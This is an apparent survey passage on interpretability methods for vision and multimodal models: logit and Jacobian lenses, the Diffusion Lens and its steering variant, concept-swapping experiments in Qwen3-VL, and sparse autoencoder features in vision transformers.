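### Reading patches with a classifier's head

Despite these problems, reading with the wrong layer's head sometimes gives sensible results. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Sonia Joseph presents Prisma, a toolkit for inspecting vision transformers. One of its tools uses a model trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The model's classification head normally reads only the class token, but the tool applies it to every patch instead and shows each patch's top class as an emoji.

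For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classification head labeled the cat's patches as cat and the toilet's patches as toilet at the final layer, although the model was never trained to label individual patches. Just before the ninth block, it labeled the cat as a dog, and it switched to cat just before the tenth. The classification head may fit the earlier layer badly, so the dog label does not establish that the model first mistook the cat for a dog.

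The vocabulary also limits this readout. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prisma* that vision transformers have no standard dictionary to decode into. The 1,000 classes include a traffic light but no plain "red", so even a perfect readout couldn't tell us the lamp's color. Joseph also found the center of a green apple labeled as a bagel. For a question about color, reading the encoder in the decoder's vocabulary would be better.

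### The Jacobian lens

That requires a way to account for all the computation between the encoder layer and the decoder's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for language models, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how a small change to an intermediate state would, on average, change the final states.

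Let $H^{l}$ be the hidden states of all positions after layer $l$, stacked into one long vector, and let $D_k$ be the matrix of derivatives of layer $k$'s update with respect to its input. Since each layer adds its update to what it receives, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial H^{L}}{\partial H^{l}} = (I + D_L)\cdots(I + D_{l+1}) = I + \sum_{k} D_k + \sum_{j>k} D_j D_k + \cdots$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the direct route, in which the vector stays in the residual stream unchanged until the end. The next sum covers routes through one later layer, the sum after that covers routes through two, and so on. The logit lens keeps only the $I$ term.

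These derivatives depend on the input. On a single prompt, they mix a vector's general tendency to make the model say "red" with whatever use that prompt happens to make of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over 1,000 prompts, over starting positions $i$ and over all positions $j$ from $i$ onward:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,i,\,j\ge i}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{l}}\right]$$

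The result is one matrix per layer. To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the decoder's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_i^l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_l\,h_i^l)\big)$$

In the invented example of the previous section, the state at the lamp after layer 10 was (1, 1, 5), which the logit lens read as "ish". Suppose that the later layers, on average, add twice the third number to the first and then set the third to zero. The matrix then turns the state into (11, 1, 0), and "red" scores highest at 5.2, ahead of "light" at 3.8 and "ish" at 0. The state at layer 10 already contained the color, but in a form that only later layers would turn into a word.

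Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one case, they told the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. At a token in the middle of the copied sentence, the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" as the layers got deeper, then switched to the next piece of the sentence in the last layers. They report that the tuned lens is less useful for this kind of content because it tends to skip ahead to the output. However, the Jacobian lens's readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

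The lens also gives a direction for each word $w$, $J_l^{\top}u_w$, where $u_w$ is the word's unembedding vector. Moving along this direction raises the word's score fastest (before normalization). To test whether the readings affect the model's output, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped the item's component for another item's. They also split each concept's full vector into a part that 16 such word directions could reconstruct and a remainder. The reconstructed part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

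The lens finds the small part of a state that the model can readily express in words. This helps explain the model's output, but it leaves most of the state unread.

### Carrying the lens back into the encoder

The chain rule also applies to the components before the decoder. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) use it to continue the derivatives backward through the connector and into the vision encoder. Their Multimodal Concept Lens has one version for the encoder and one for the decoder, and both return words from the decoder's vocabulary.

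For the encoder version, let $e_p^{l}$ be the state of patch $p$ after encoder layer $l$, let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of patches, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the text positions in the decoder. The lens is

$$J_l^{E} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\frac{\partial h_q^{L}}{\partial e_p^{l}}\right]$$

where the average runs over examples $x$, each with a picture, a question and an answer. The matrix has as many columns as an encoder vector has numbers and as many rows as a decoder vector has, so the mismatch in length is no longer a problem.

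The decoder version needs more care, because its sequence mixes image tokens, text tokens and template tokens (the formatting marks around the user's message). With 576 image tokens, 20 text tokens and 4 template tokens, a plain average would give the image 96% of the weight. Huang and Wang average within each group first and then across the three groups, so each gets a third:

$$J_l^{D} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{p\in c}\;\sum_{q\in\mathcal{Q},\,q\ge p}\frac{\partial h_q^{L}}{\partial h_p^{l}}\right]$$

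Both versions leave out the image positions on the output side. The decoder generates no text there, and the terms from so many positions would outweigh the effects on the text.

This lens reads the encoder through the average behavior of the connector and decoder, so "red" appears only if the encoder represents the color in a form that the rest of the model can use. If "red" is missing, either the encoder didn't represent the color or the connector and decoder rarely use that information.

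### Subtracting the average picture

At first the lens worked well at the pre-answer position and poorly on pictures. The same words, such as "photo" and "image", came out on top for almost every photograph and buried the name of the object. Huang and Wang assume that visual states share a large component that has nothing to do with the particular picture. They compute the average state $\mu_l$ over a set of ordinary reference photographs and subtract it before reading:

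$$\text{lens}(h,\mu_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_l\,(h-\mu_l))\big)$$

This step, reference centering, ranks words by how the picture differs from an average one. The test used 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object and averaged all the visual tokens at decoder layer 32 of Qwen3-VL-8B. The object's name was among the top ten words for 69.5% of the photographs with centering, compared with 0.8% without it.

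Centering doesn't always help. It lowered the rate from 6.3% to 1.6% when every visual token was read separately and each word's highest score was kept. Anyone reading only the few tokens at a traffic light therefore has reason to try it both with and without centering.

### Object names and colors at different depths

Huang and Wang used centering to follow the object names through all of Qwen3-VL-8B, giving the model the picture without a question. The names became easier to read toward the end of the encoder and stayed about as readable through the connector. They became harder to read at the start of the decoder, then easier again in its later layers.

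The dip can't be the point where the model lost the object. Visual tokens here draw only on the picture, and apart from the features that Qwen3-VL adds after its first three layers, later layers receive only what earlier ones passed on. If the object's name becomes readable again, the information was there all along in a form that the lens missed, so a dip in readability alone is not enough to locate an error.

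Maps that label single patches are better suited to the traffic light case. In a kitchen photograph, a banana was labeled "yellow", an apple "red", and a bowl "blue". In a desk photograph, the patches on a plant pot read as "cup" at encoder layer 18 and as "plant" at layer 25. Labels for materials were more scattered than those for colors. These are two chosen scenes, and the threshold for labeling a patch is loose. Each patch shows the best word from a short list if that word ranks among the top 10,000 in the vocabulary, so thousands of other words may rank above "red" on a patch marked "red".

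The pre-answer position has a different weakness, which is that a word can reach the top ten there because of the language prior. For 100 questions about photographs, Huang and Wang compared readings with and without the picture, and with and without a sentence naming the answer. Both made the right word easier to read, and the sentence usually helped more. But for a question about a skateboard trick, the correct word "grind" already ranked ninth with a blank image and no sentence naming the answer. Only a comparison with a blank image shows how much the picture added.

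### How the question changes the readings

A photograph contains many things the model could name, so the model also has to select the right one. For each of 100 photographs, Huang and Wang chose three visible objects and wrote a question about each that didn't name it. A photograph counted as a success at a given layer only if the object asked about ranked above the other two for all three questions. This is a strict test because a model that always favored the most prominent object would score zero.

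In Qwen3-VL-8B the success rate was close to zero in the early decoder layers and rose sharply in the middle ones. It rose much less when a gray image replaced the photograph, so the questions were mostly selecting among things in the photograph. In one picture of a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right, a question about the left object made "cup" easier to read than "book". It also made "blue" easier to read than a question about the right object did, although it wasn't about color.

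The paper calls these middle layers a workspace, a term that Gurnee and colleagues borrowed from a theory of human consciousness. Huang and Wang set the workspace's boundaries by hand, partly from the same curves that they then describe as rising inside it, and they acknowledge that those curves are not independent evidence for the boundaries.

During training, object names also become readable before the model can select the one a question asks about. Huang and Wang trained a connector between a frozen CLIP encoder and a frozen Gemma decoder for 12,000 steps and tested it along the way on the picture of the cup and the book. Both names became readable early, but "book" ranked higher whichever object the question was about. Differences between the questions became clearer only after 1,000 steps, and at the later checkpoints the correct object ranked higher for each question. This is a single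 picture, but the early stage looks just like a utilization failure, since information about the cup was present and the model didn't use it when asked about the cup.

### Changing the answer by changing a concept

To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, Huang and Wang showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of national flags and asked for the country or its capital. They then replaced the part of the decoder's state that stood for one country with the corresponding part for another. If $P_l$ projects a state onto the chosen word directions at layer $l$, the edited state is

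$$h' = (I - P_l)\,h^{\text{source}} + P_l\,h^{\text{target}}$$

where the two states come from runs on the two flags with the same question. Everything outside the chosen directions stays as it was.

The result depends on which directions are chosen to represent a country. They can be chosen by listing forms of its name, such as "Canada" and "Canadian", or by a greedy search. The search adds one word direction at a time to reconstruct how the state for the country's flag differs from the states for other flags. For Canada, it also selected "maple", which ranked only 116th in the ordinary reading.

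When the question was about the country itself, either choice of directions redirected nearly every answer. Questions about the capital were harder to redirect, because the model has to get from the country to the city. Five greedily chosen directions per country redirected nearly every answer, while the broadest list of name forms, with about eight, redirected fewer than half. The search couldn't use words from the capital's name, so it couldn't succeed by inserting the answer directly. Swapping only the two country names, as Gurnee and colleagues did, left the model's answer for the Canadian flag's capital as "Ottawa", but replacing 25 directions per country changed it to "Canberra".

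A larger number of directions can't explain this advantage, since five directions outperformed eight. However, the comparisons were with other chosen sets and with replacing the whole state, not with an equal number of random directions. Longer chains of reasoning were also less reliable. For example, after a change from Denmark to Jamaica, the model answered a question about the capital's airport code with "SIN" instead of the correct "KIN".

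The researchers also tested whether the country's component was sufficient and necessary for the model to name the capital. Using 35 directions, they copied the component from a normal run into a run on a gray image, which restored the right capital in about 85% of cases. Replacing the component in the normal run with its gray-image version rarely broke the answer, and both tests succeeded in only 15% of cases. The model apparently had other ways to reach the capital, so we can't conclude that a model makes no use of a concept just because removing it leaves the answer unchanged.

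All these edits were in the decoder. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, edited the encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B instead. They took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text, and mapped it into the encoder's space using only a rotation fitted on 1,446 other words. When they added the direction to the patches of a dog photograph after the last encoder layer, the model answered "elephant". Such edits changed the reported object only in the region where the researchers applied them.

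### Results across model families

Huang and Wang repeated the main tests on nine models from three families. In all three families, the question's influence on the readings grew mainly in the estimated workspace, but other results varied.

| Family | Object names in the visual states | Selection by question as models get larger | Recovery of the capital from the country's component as models get larger |
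|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (2B, 8B, 32B) | Easier to read in later decoder layers than in the encoder | Improves | Falls |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | Easier to read in later decoder layers than in the encoder | Improves | Rises |
| DeepSeek-VL2 (Tiny, Small, full) | Hard to read throughout Small; drop sharply in the last few layers of the full model | Improves from Tiny to Small, then levels off | Rises |

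In every model family, replacing the country's component broke fewer answers in larger models. This fits the idea that larger models have more backup routes, and makes failed attempts to break an answer harder to interpret in those models.

### Where Jacobian readings fall short

A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but the lens applies it to a whole state. Suppose a later layer writes "red" only when some component of the state passes a threshold. Small changes to that component have a large effect near the threshold and none elsewhere. Averaging the derivative over both cases gives a moderate slope that fits neither.

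Averaging over inputs can also hide information the model uses. The decoder may use the lamp's color only when the question is about color. Most questions in the examples used to build the lens are about something else, so the average gives the color little weight, and "red" ranks low even for a photograph where the model would correctly name the color if asked. Effects that are positive in some contexts and negative in others can cancel out.

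Two methods have made some progress on the noise in early layers, though in text-only models. Huang and Wang describe one that keeps only the pairs of positions with the largest derivatives. Keeping the top 20% of pairs recovered more intermediate concepts on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B. The other, R-lens, replaces ordinary derivatives with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output among the inputs that produced it. R-lens makes some concepts readable at earlier layers.

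Concepts that take several tokens are hard to read because the unembedding matrix has one row per token. A "traffic light" can appear only as "traffic" or "light", and adding the two directions doesn't help, because the sum is the same for any word order. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) use the single-token readings as clues to the full phrase. The model completes each promising first token into a phrase, and their method derives a vector for that phrase and compares it with the state. On 2,400 text prompts and five language models, the right phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with R-lens. When they added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2–98.8% of cases, so most misses occurred because the method never proposed it. The method also uses the prompt to suggest phrases,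 and nobody has yet shown that it works as well when the evidence is an image.

Even a lens that handled phrases perfectly would return only words. "Red" and "light" give little information about the lamp's exact shade, outline or texture, and the model may have gotten one of these details wrong.

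## Rendering intermediate layers as pictures

A picture can show a shade or an outline that no single word captures, but producing one from a hidden state requires a component that turns vectors into images. Text-to-image models already have such a component, the generator that makes an image from the text encoder's vectors. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) gave the generator vectors from the encoder's intermediate layers instead of its last one, to see how the encoder builds up the meaning of a prompt.

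### The Diffusion Lens step by step

Let $h^l$ be the hidden states of all positions after layer $l$ of a text encoder with $L$ layers. Normally the generator, written here as Diff, works from the last layer. The lens swaps in an earlier one:

$$I = \text{Diff}(\text{Norm}(h^L)) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad I_l = \text{Diff}(\text{Norm}(h^l))$$

The procedure is short:

1. Run the text encoder on the prompt and keep the states of every position after layer $l$, including the padding tokens that fill the prompt up to a fixed length.
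2. Apply the encoder's final normalization to them.
3. Give the result to the image generator in place of the usual text vectors.
4. Generate pictures from several seeds, which set the random noise that the generator starts from.
5. Repeat for other layers and record what each picture contains.

The method requires no training of either network or of any added component. Like the logit lens, it treats an intermediate state as if the remaining layers did nothing. But it reads the whole prompt at once, so a red lamp in the picture doesn't show which position contained "red". Without the normalization step, the pictures were meaningless.

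Toker and colleagues tested Deep Floyd, whose text encoder, T5-XXL, comes from a language model, and Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP text encoder. They generated pictures from every fourth layer, using four seeds per prompt. Ten annotators and GPT-4V answered about 66,560 yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether a certain object appeared. The main results include only prompts for which the last layer gave correct pictures, so they describe how successful prompts develop.

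### Objects first, then their colors and relations

Simple content became drawable much earlier than combinations did. These are the depths for Deep Floyd, whose last layer is number 24:

| Prompt | Example | Layers where correct pictures emerged |
|---|---|---|
| One object | "A cow" | 4–16 |
| One object with a color | "A yellow dolphin" | 16–20 |
| Two objects with colors | "A pink snail and an orange donut" | 20–24 |

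In Deep Floyd, both colors of a two-object prompt often showed up in early layers, but on the wrong things. In one example with a raccoon and a rocket, the pictures contained blue and pink much earlier, but the rocket turned blue only in the last layer. Stable Diffusion usually showed both objects before both colors.

Spatial relations also appeared only in late layers. For "A cake on a cloud", the image from layer 8 showed a cake decorated with a cloud, the image from layer 20 showed clouds as frosting, and only the image from the last layer showed the cake on the cloud. Toker and colleagues describe the early states as a "bag of concepts", in which the items are present but not yet connected. A picture that contains red and a traffic light therefore does not show that the encoder has connected the two.

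With Deep Floyd's encoder, the object that appeared first was more often the noun that the other depended on grammatically (51–52% of prompts, wherever that noun stood in the sentence), while with Stable Diffusion's encoder it was more often the noun mentioned first (55–58%).

In 11.9% of the Deep Floyd cases, one object appeared at one layer and the other object replaced it at a later layer. Some of the replaced objects reappeared in layers near the top. Information about these objects must have survived in between, as with the object names that faded and returned in Qwen3-VL-8B, but in a form that the generator couldn't draw.

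### Common and uncommon concepts

Toker and colleagues also compared familiar animals, such as the kangaroo, with obscure ones, such as the dik-dik, a small antelope. They counted an animal as familiar if its Wikipedia page had at least 1,500 daily views and as obscure if it had fewer than 800, and they confirmed that the familiar names were also more frequent in a large collection of image captions. Familiar animals appeared as early as layer 8, while accurate pictures of obscure ones came mostly from the top layers.

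Across successive layers, Deep Floyd's pictures of an uncommon animal tended to show first some kind of animal, then one from the right broad group, such as mammals, and finally the right species. Stable Diffusion's first meaningful picture already looked much like the final animal. In pictures of 30 celebrities, a human figure appeared early, but a recognizable face appeared only in the final layers.

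The paper takes this as evidence that encoders retrieve knowledge gradually, contrary to work that places facts in specific layers. The pictures don't establish this, though, because a recognizable face requires many more details to be right at once than "a person" does. If the generator renders early states poorly, it would lose the face first, even if the encoder had retrieved it by layer 4.

### Wrong pictures traced back through the layers

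The final pictures were wrong for 10–25% of prompts in most categories, and more often for prompts about two colored objects. When a prompt about one colored object or a spatial relation failed, an earlier layer had given a correct picture in about 80% of cases. When a prompt about a celebrity or an uncommon animal failed, an earlier layer had almost never given a correct picture, presumably because the encoder didn't have the information at any layer.

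Similar errors in the final image can arise in different ways. Deep Floyd got a color wrong for both "A green cat and a blue rocket" and "A black bird and a green bear". For the first prompt, intermediate layers produced a green cat and a blue rocket separately, so the encoder seems to have failed to combine them. For the second, the bear was black at every layer. Toker and colleagues suggest that the common phrase "black bear" biased the model, which would make this error a text-only version of the language prior.

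Among two-object prompts that failed at least 75% of the time, 40% in Deep Floyd and 70% in Stable Diffusion had at least one object that did not appear properly at any earlier layer. In the rest, each object had its correct color at some earlier layer.

These counts probably overstate how often the encoder was right at an earlier layer, because one correct picture from any of those layers is enough to count. Deep Floyd yields six pictures before the last one for each seed. If each had an independent 25% chance of being right, at least one would be right in $1 - 0.75^6 = 82\%$ of cases. Requiring success at two neighboring layers, or on most seeds, would be a stricter test.

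### Drawing a single attention head

The same idea works on image encoders if a generator accepts their output. Kandinsky 2.2 accepts the output of a CLIP image encoder that has 48 layers with 16 attention heads each. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) applied the Diffusion Lens to that encoder's residual stream and got pictures that began to resemble the input photograph around layer 30.

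However, such a picture mixes the contributions of every head and feed-forward block up to that layer. Drawing one head's output by itself didn't help much. Many heads gave similar pictures that matched neither the photograph nor the residual stream, probably because a single update looks nothing like the full sum that the generator normally receives. Amplifying one head and letting the encoder run on has a different drawback, because later layers react to the change and add indirect effects.

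The Diffusion Steering Lens avoids both problems. It runs the encoder on the photograph and on an image of random noise. Let $x$ be the head's output for the photograph and $x^*$ its output for the noise. In the noise run, the method replaces the head's output with

$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*)$$

where $\alpha$ is 100. It then overwrites the output of every later head and feed-forward block with its value from the unmodified noise run, a step known as patching. Since each part of the encoder only adds to the residual stream, the final state is

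$$h^L_{\text{new}} = h^{L*} + \alpha\,(x - x^*)$$

where $h^{L*}$ is the final state for pure noise. Whatever the generator draws beyond noise must come from this one head's direct contribution or from the generator itself.

Values of $\alpha$ above 10 gave stable pictures, while low values gave noisy ones. However, the large multiplier hides how big the contribution was, so a head that barely affects the encoder's output can get as clear a picture as an important one.

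Takatsuki and colleagues therefore checked the pictures by removing heads. Removing a head tended to change the encoder's output more when the head's picture resembled the photograph. Pictures from the plain Diffusion Lens predicted the effect of removal less well. Removing some heads with faithful pictures still made little difference, which the researchers attribute to other components compensating for the loss. Another possible explanation is that the pictures don't show how large each head's contribution is.

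In their other, more specific test, they pasted an object, such as a flower, onto photographs and asked LLaVA-NeXT whether each head's picture clearly showed that object as its main subject. They then removed the heads that got a "yes", starting from the last layer, which moved the encoder's output back toward its output for the original photograph. Removing the same number of "no" heads from the same layers had less effect over 50 random draws. Removing the "yes" heads worked nearly as well as removing heads selected by directly measuring how their removal changed the output. Results were similar for pasted clocks, cars, Santas and fences.

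This is good evidence that the pictures reflect what the heads contribute, although it comes from one encoder and eight photographs. The method also renders the encoder's summary of the whole image, not the patch vectors that LLaVA uses.

### What the generator adds by itself

The most serious objection to all these pictures is that generators produce plausible images from any input. A state from layer 8 is unlike anything the generator was trained on, and prompts always leave details for it to fill in. If the image from layer 8 shows a red traffic light, the red might come from the encoder or from the generator's tendency to draw traffic lights red.

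Such habits can override the prompt. Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, found that Stable Diffusion 3.0 fails to draw the Earth in the color a prompt asks for. They also measured the distance between the values in text vectors from early and final layers. Over 100 prompts, it was 0.20 before the final normalization and 0.05 after it. Forcing the mean and spread to match reduced the distance to 0.03 but blurred the differences between words, so statistical closeness alone doesn't make a state readable.

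The easiest control is to generate the picture with several seeds. Any detail that changes with the seed comes from the generator. A detail that stays the same may still be the generator's default, since every seed could give a blue Earth. Unusual prompts help rule this out, because a generator is unlikely to produce a yellow dolphin by default. For the same reason, the color experiments are more convincing than those on cows or celebrities.

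A baseline from the same layer tests the objection more directly. Won and colleagues define an omitted attribute $b$ of an object $A$ as one that makes almost no difference to the generated pictures $x$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x \mid A, b)\,\|\,p(x \mid A)\big) \approx 0$$

We can make the same comparison at any layer. For example, we can draw pictures from layer 8 for "a red traffic light" and for "a traffic light", then count the red lamps in each set. Only the excess in the first set is evidence that layer 8 encodes "red". Comparing common and uncommon animals is a partial version of this control, since both groups pass through the same layers, but poor readability could still hurt the pictures of uncommon animals more.

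The scoring needs checking too. Toker and colleagues told annotators to lean toward "yes", which favors early layers. Agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.87 for familiar animals but only 0.48 for whether one of two objects was present, probably because early pictures often blend the objects. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) synthesized images for concepts at different layers of the model Gemma, and many of the images contained written words describing the concept instead of a depiction of it. A scorer should record these separately, because they are evidence of a link to the word but not of visual detail.

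All these controls guard against over-interpreting a picture. They do little to prevent the opposite error of concluding that the state lacks information when the generator can't draw it.

### Intermediate layers in newer image generators

That opposite error can be severe in newer models. Qwen-Image uses a vision-language model as its encoder. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave this encoder prompts rendered as pages and passed its states to the generator. On 102 test prompts, the score was 86.77% with states from the last layer and 5.39% with states from the layer just before it. The earlier layer still held information about the prompt, since its states for the page and for the equivalent text were more alike than at the last layer (0.908 against 0.712). They conclude that the generator can use only the kind of state it was trained on. If the earlier states went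 in without the final normalization, that alone might explain much of the drop.

According to *Semantic Routing* (2026), generators typically read the second-to-last layer rather than the last, and HunyuanVideo-1.5, a video generator, reads the third from last. Before using the Diffusion Lens on a new model, one has to find out which layer its generator reads.

Training a generator on other layers avoids the mismatch. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that averaging the normalized states of all layers of a language model such as Mistral-7B gave much better results than using only the last layer. For T5, averaging made almost no difference. In *DiT-Air* (2025), layers 28 and 42 of a 56-layer language model balanced word-level detail and overall meaning better than the last layer did. So intermediate layers contain useful information about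 the prompt. However, a generator trained on them may also learn to do some of the processing that the later layers would have done, so its pictures don't show what the encoder itself had computed by that layer.

Won and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether early layers retain what the final picture lacks. They also offer a theoretical argument. Because the encoder computes its final state from earlier ones, an earlier state must have at least as much information $\mathcal{I}$ about the prompt $Y$:

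$$\mathcal{I}(Y; h^l) \ge \mathcal{I}(Y; h^L)$$

This is true, but the two sides can be equal, and the inequality doesn't show whether the generator can use the information. The experiment is more informative. It added a fifth of the normalized layer-1 state to the final state during the early steps of image generation, when the layout forms. The test prompts described unusual images, such as a knitted Mona Lisa, and an automated judge estimated the probability that each picture matched its prompt. For landmarks in unusual materials, the average probability rose from 0.525 to 0.716 in Stable Diffusion 3.0. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed no gain in that category (0.516 to 0.514) but improved in most others.

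In Stable Diffusion 3.0, using the layer-1 state instead of adding it also helped with the landmarks, which scored 0.630. This method is close to the Diffusion Lens, but the generator still received a summary vector from the last layer. The result supports the finding that early layers can retain attributes missing from the final picture. It doesn't show that those layers had already linked the attribute to the right object, since the final state may have done that.

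The depths reported for Deep Floyd and Stable Diffusion 2.1 don't hold for newer models. *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) measured how far through the text encoder the image in a simile, such as the swan in "a dancer like a swan", first becomes detectable. The figure was 8% for the CLIP encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, 17–20% for their T5 encoders, and 68% for the encoder of Qwen-Image. It was 54% for PixArt, which also uses a T5 encoder, so the depth can differ widely even between encoders of the same type.

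Unified models, which both answer questions and draw, could bring the method closer to diagnosing a wrong answer about a photograph. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) replaces one token's hidden state in a drawing request with the hidden state of a word from a separate text, in models such as BAGEL and Show-o2. This reads a single position instead of a whole prompt. But the layers after the insertion point still process the inserted state, so the picture may include details that the original layer hadn't yet computed.

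## Features found at each depth and why some resist interpretation

A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into parts, called features, without needing an image generator or a fixed list of words. People then look at the images that activate a feature and try to name it. This works at every depth of a vision encoder, though the middle layers are the hardest to interpret.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a state

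Neurons, here meaning the individual numbers in a state, would be the simplest parts to examine, but many of them are polysemantic, which means each responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across several neurons.

Suppose each state had only two numbers, one per neuron, and the network stored three concepts in them: "red" along (0.8, 0.6), "fur" along (0.8, −0.6) and "wheel" along (−1, 0). A red patch might then have the state (4, 3) and a furry one (4, −3). The first neuron is 4 for both, so the images that activate it most would include both traffic lights and cats, and no single label would fit it.

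A sparse autoencoder learns directions like these from a large number of recorded states. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, used the top-k version. For a state $x$ with $d$ numbers, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives a score to each of $f$ features, where $f$ is usually much larger than $d$. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores as the features' activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of at most $k$ directions plus a fixed shift $b$.

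Suppose the encoder in the invented example scores a state by its dot product with each direction, and $b$ is zero. The state (4, 3) scores 5 for "red", 1.4 for "fur" and −4 for "wheel". With $k = 1$, only the "red" score is kept, and 5 × (0.8, 0.6) reconstructs (4, 3) exactly. The autoencoder has separated two concepts that the first neuron does not distinguish.

Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ to minimize

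$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}\|^2, \qquad \epsilon = x - \hat{x}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second trains up to 256 features that have stopped activating on any input to predict the part of the state that the active features missed, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is that prediction. Kim and colleagues gave this term a weight of $\alpha = 1/32$. An older version of the method penalizes the total size of the activations instead of fixing $k$. Neither version has a term for whether people can understand the features.

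Kim and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for every layer they studied in three vision transformers: one trained to classify photographs (which they call ViT), CLIP, and DINOv2, trained on images without labels. They trained the autoencoders on the states of the class token and all the patches of ImageNet photographs. For each layer, they chose $f$ and $k$ so that the reconstruction error was below 15% of the state's squared length. Deeper layers generally needed more features or a larger $k$ to reach this level, except for the last two.

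### From the strongest images to a label

To label a feature, one runs the model on many photographs, records the feature's activation at every patch, and looks at the photographs where it is highest. If they all contain a dog's nose, "dog's nose" becomes the label. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such labels as hypotheses that still need controlled experiments. That caution makes sense, because a label that fits the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones, and activating on red lamps doesn't show that a feature affects the answer. (Causal tests of labels use the interventions described later.)

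A feature in an early layer may activate at a single patch, so whole photographs are often not enough to interpret it. Kim and colleagues therefore also showed their raters the most strongly activated patches, much as researchers on text models show the most strongly activated words. For late layers, they added the classes of the images that activated the feature most strongly, along with logit lens output.

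### 6,600 labeled features

Using these displays, Kim and colleagues labeled 200 features in each of the 11 layers of the three models, 6,600 in all. They sorted the features into categories such as line, shape, color, texture, object, background and position, with separate categories for features that mixed several unrelated things and features nobody could interpret. To reduce subjective judgments, they repeatedly cross-checked each other's labels.

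Simple visual properties, such as colors and lines, dominated the early layers, while objects and other high-level concepts became more common with depth. These examples come from the ViT, whose layers the researchers number from 0:

| Layer | What individual features respond to |
|---|---|
| 0 | L-shaped corners; stripes |
| 1 | Grayish tones; bright highlights; diagonal lines |
| 2 | Curves; fur texture |
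| 3 | The upper half of a curve; the left side of an object |
| 5 | Animal foreheads; Roman numerals |
| 6 | Round shapes |
| 8 | Cats' eyes; a teapot's handle |
| 9 | Cats' faces; graffiti; Granny Smith apples |
| 10 | Tabby cats; freight cars |

The forehead feature activates on many kinds of animals that look quite different, so by layer 5 the model already does more than match colors and outlines. Late features that match ImageNet classes are expected in a model trained to name those classes, but the proportions of the feature categories followed similar patterns in CLIP and DINOv2, which had no such training.

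Vision encoders represent colors before objects, the reverse of the order Toker and colleagues found in text encoders, where objects could be drawn from earlier layers than their colors could. A vision encoder starts from pixels, which already contain color, but it has to work out what the object is. For a red traffic light, one would therefore look for "red" in the first few layers and "traffic light" much later.

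### Blind ratings of features and neurons

To test whether the features were easier to understand than neurons, Kim and colleagues drew 640 displays per layer at random from both, without telling the raters which was which. Raters scored each display 1 if they could interpret it, 0.5 if they were unsure, and 0 if they couldn't. The researchers rated the displays themselves, then repeated the test with 16 undergraduate and graduate students who had no specialized knowledge of the field and each spent about two hours on the task. Both groups found features significantly easier to interpret than neurons at every layer.

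Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the dip to abstract features, such as one for the narrow space between two objects and others for geometric constructs like vanishing points. The images that activate such a feature most strongly may share only a spatial arrangement, which takes considerable effort to see. Poor reconstruction is unlikely to be the main reason for the dip, since every autoencoder had to meet the same 15% limit.

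The middle layers also tended to contain two distinct groups of features, one active on many inputs and the other on only a few. The first group might be harder to label, because an image doesn't need unusual content to activate those features, but the published results don't give separate ratings for the two groups.

### Curve and position detectors

Two kinds of features could be tested more objectively than by human labeling. One was curve detectors, which were already known from convolutional networks, an older type of image model. Kim and colleagues drew synthetic curves with different angles and amounts of bend, and recorded each detector's highest activation at each angle. The detectors in the ViT's second layer each responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range of angles.

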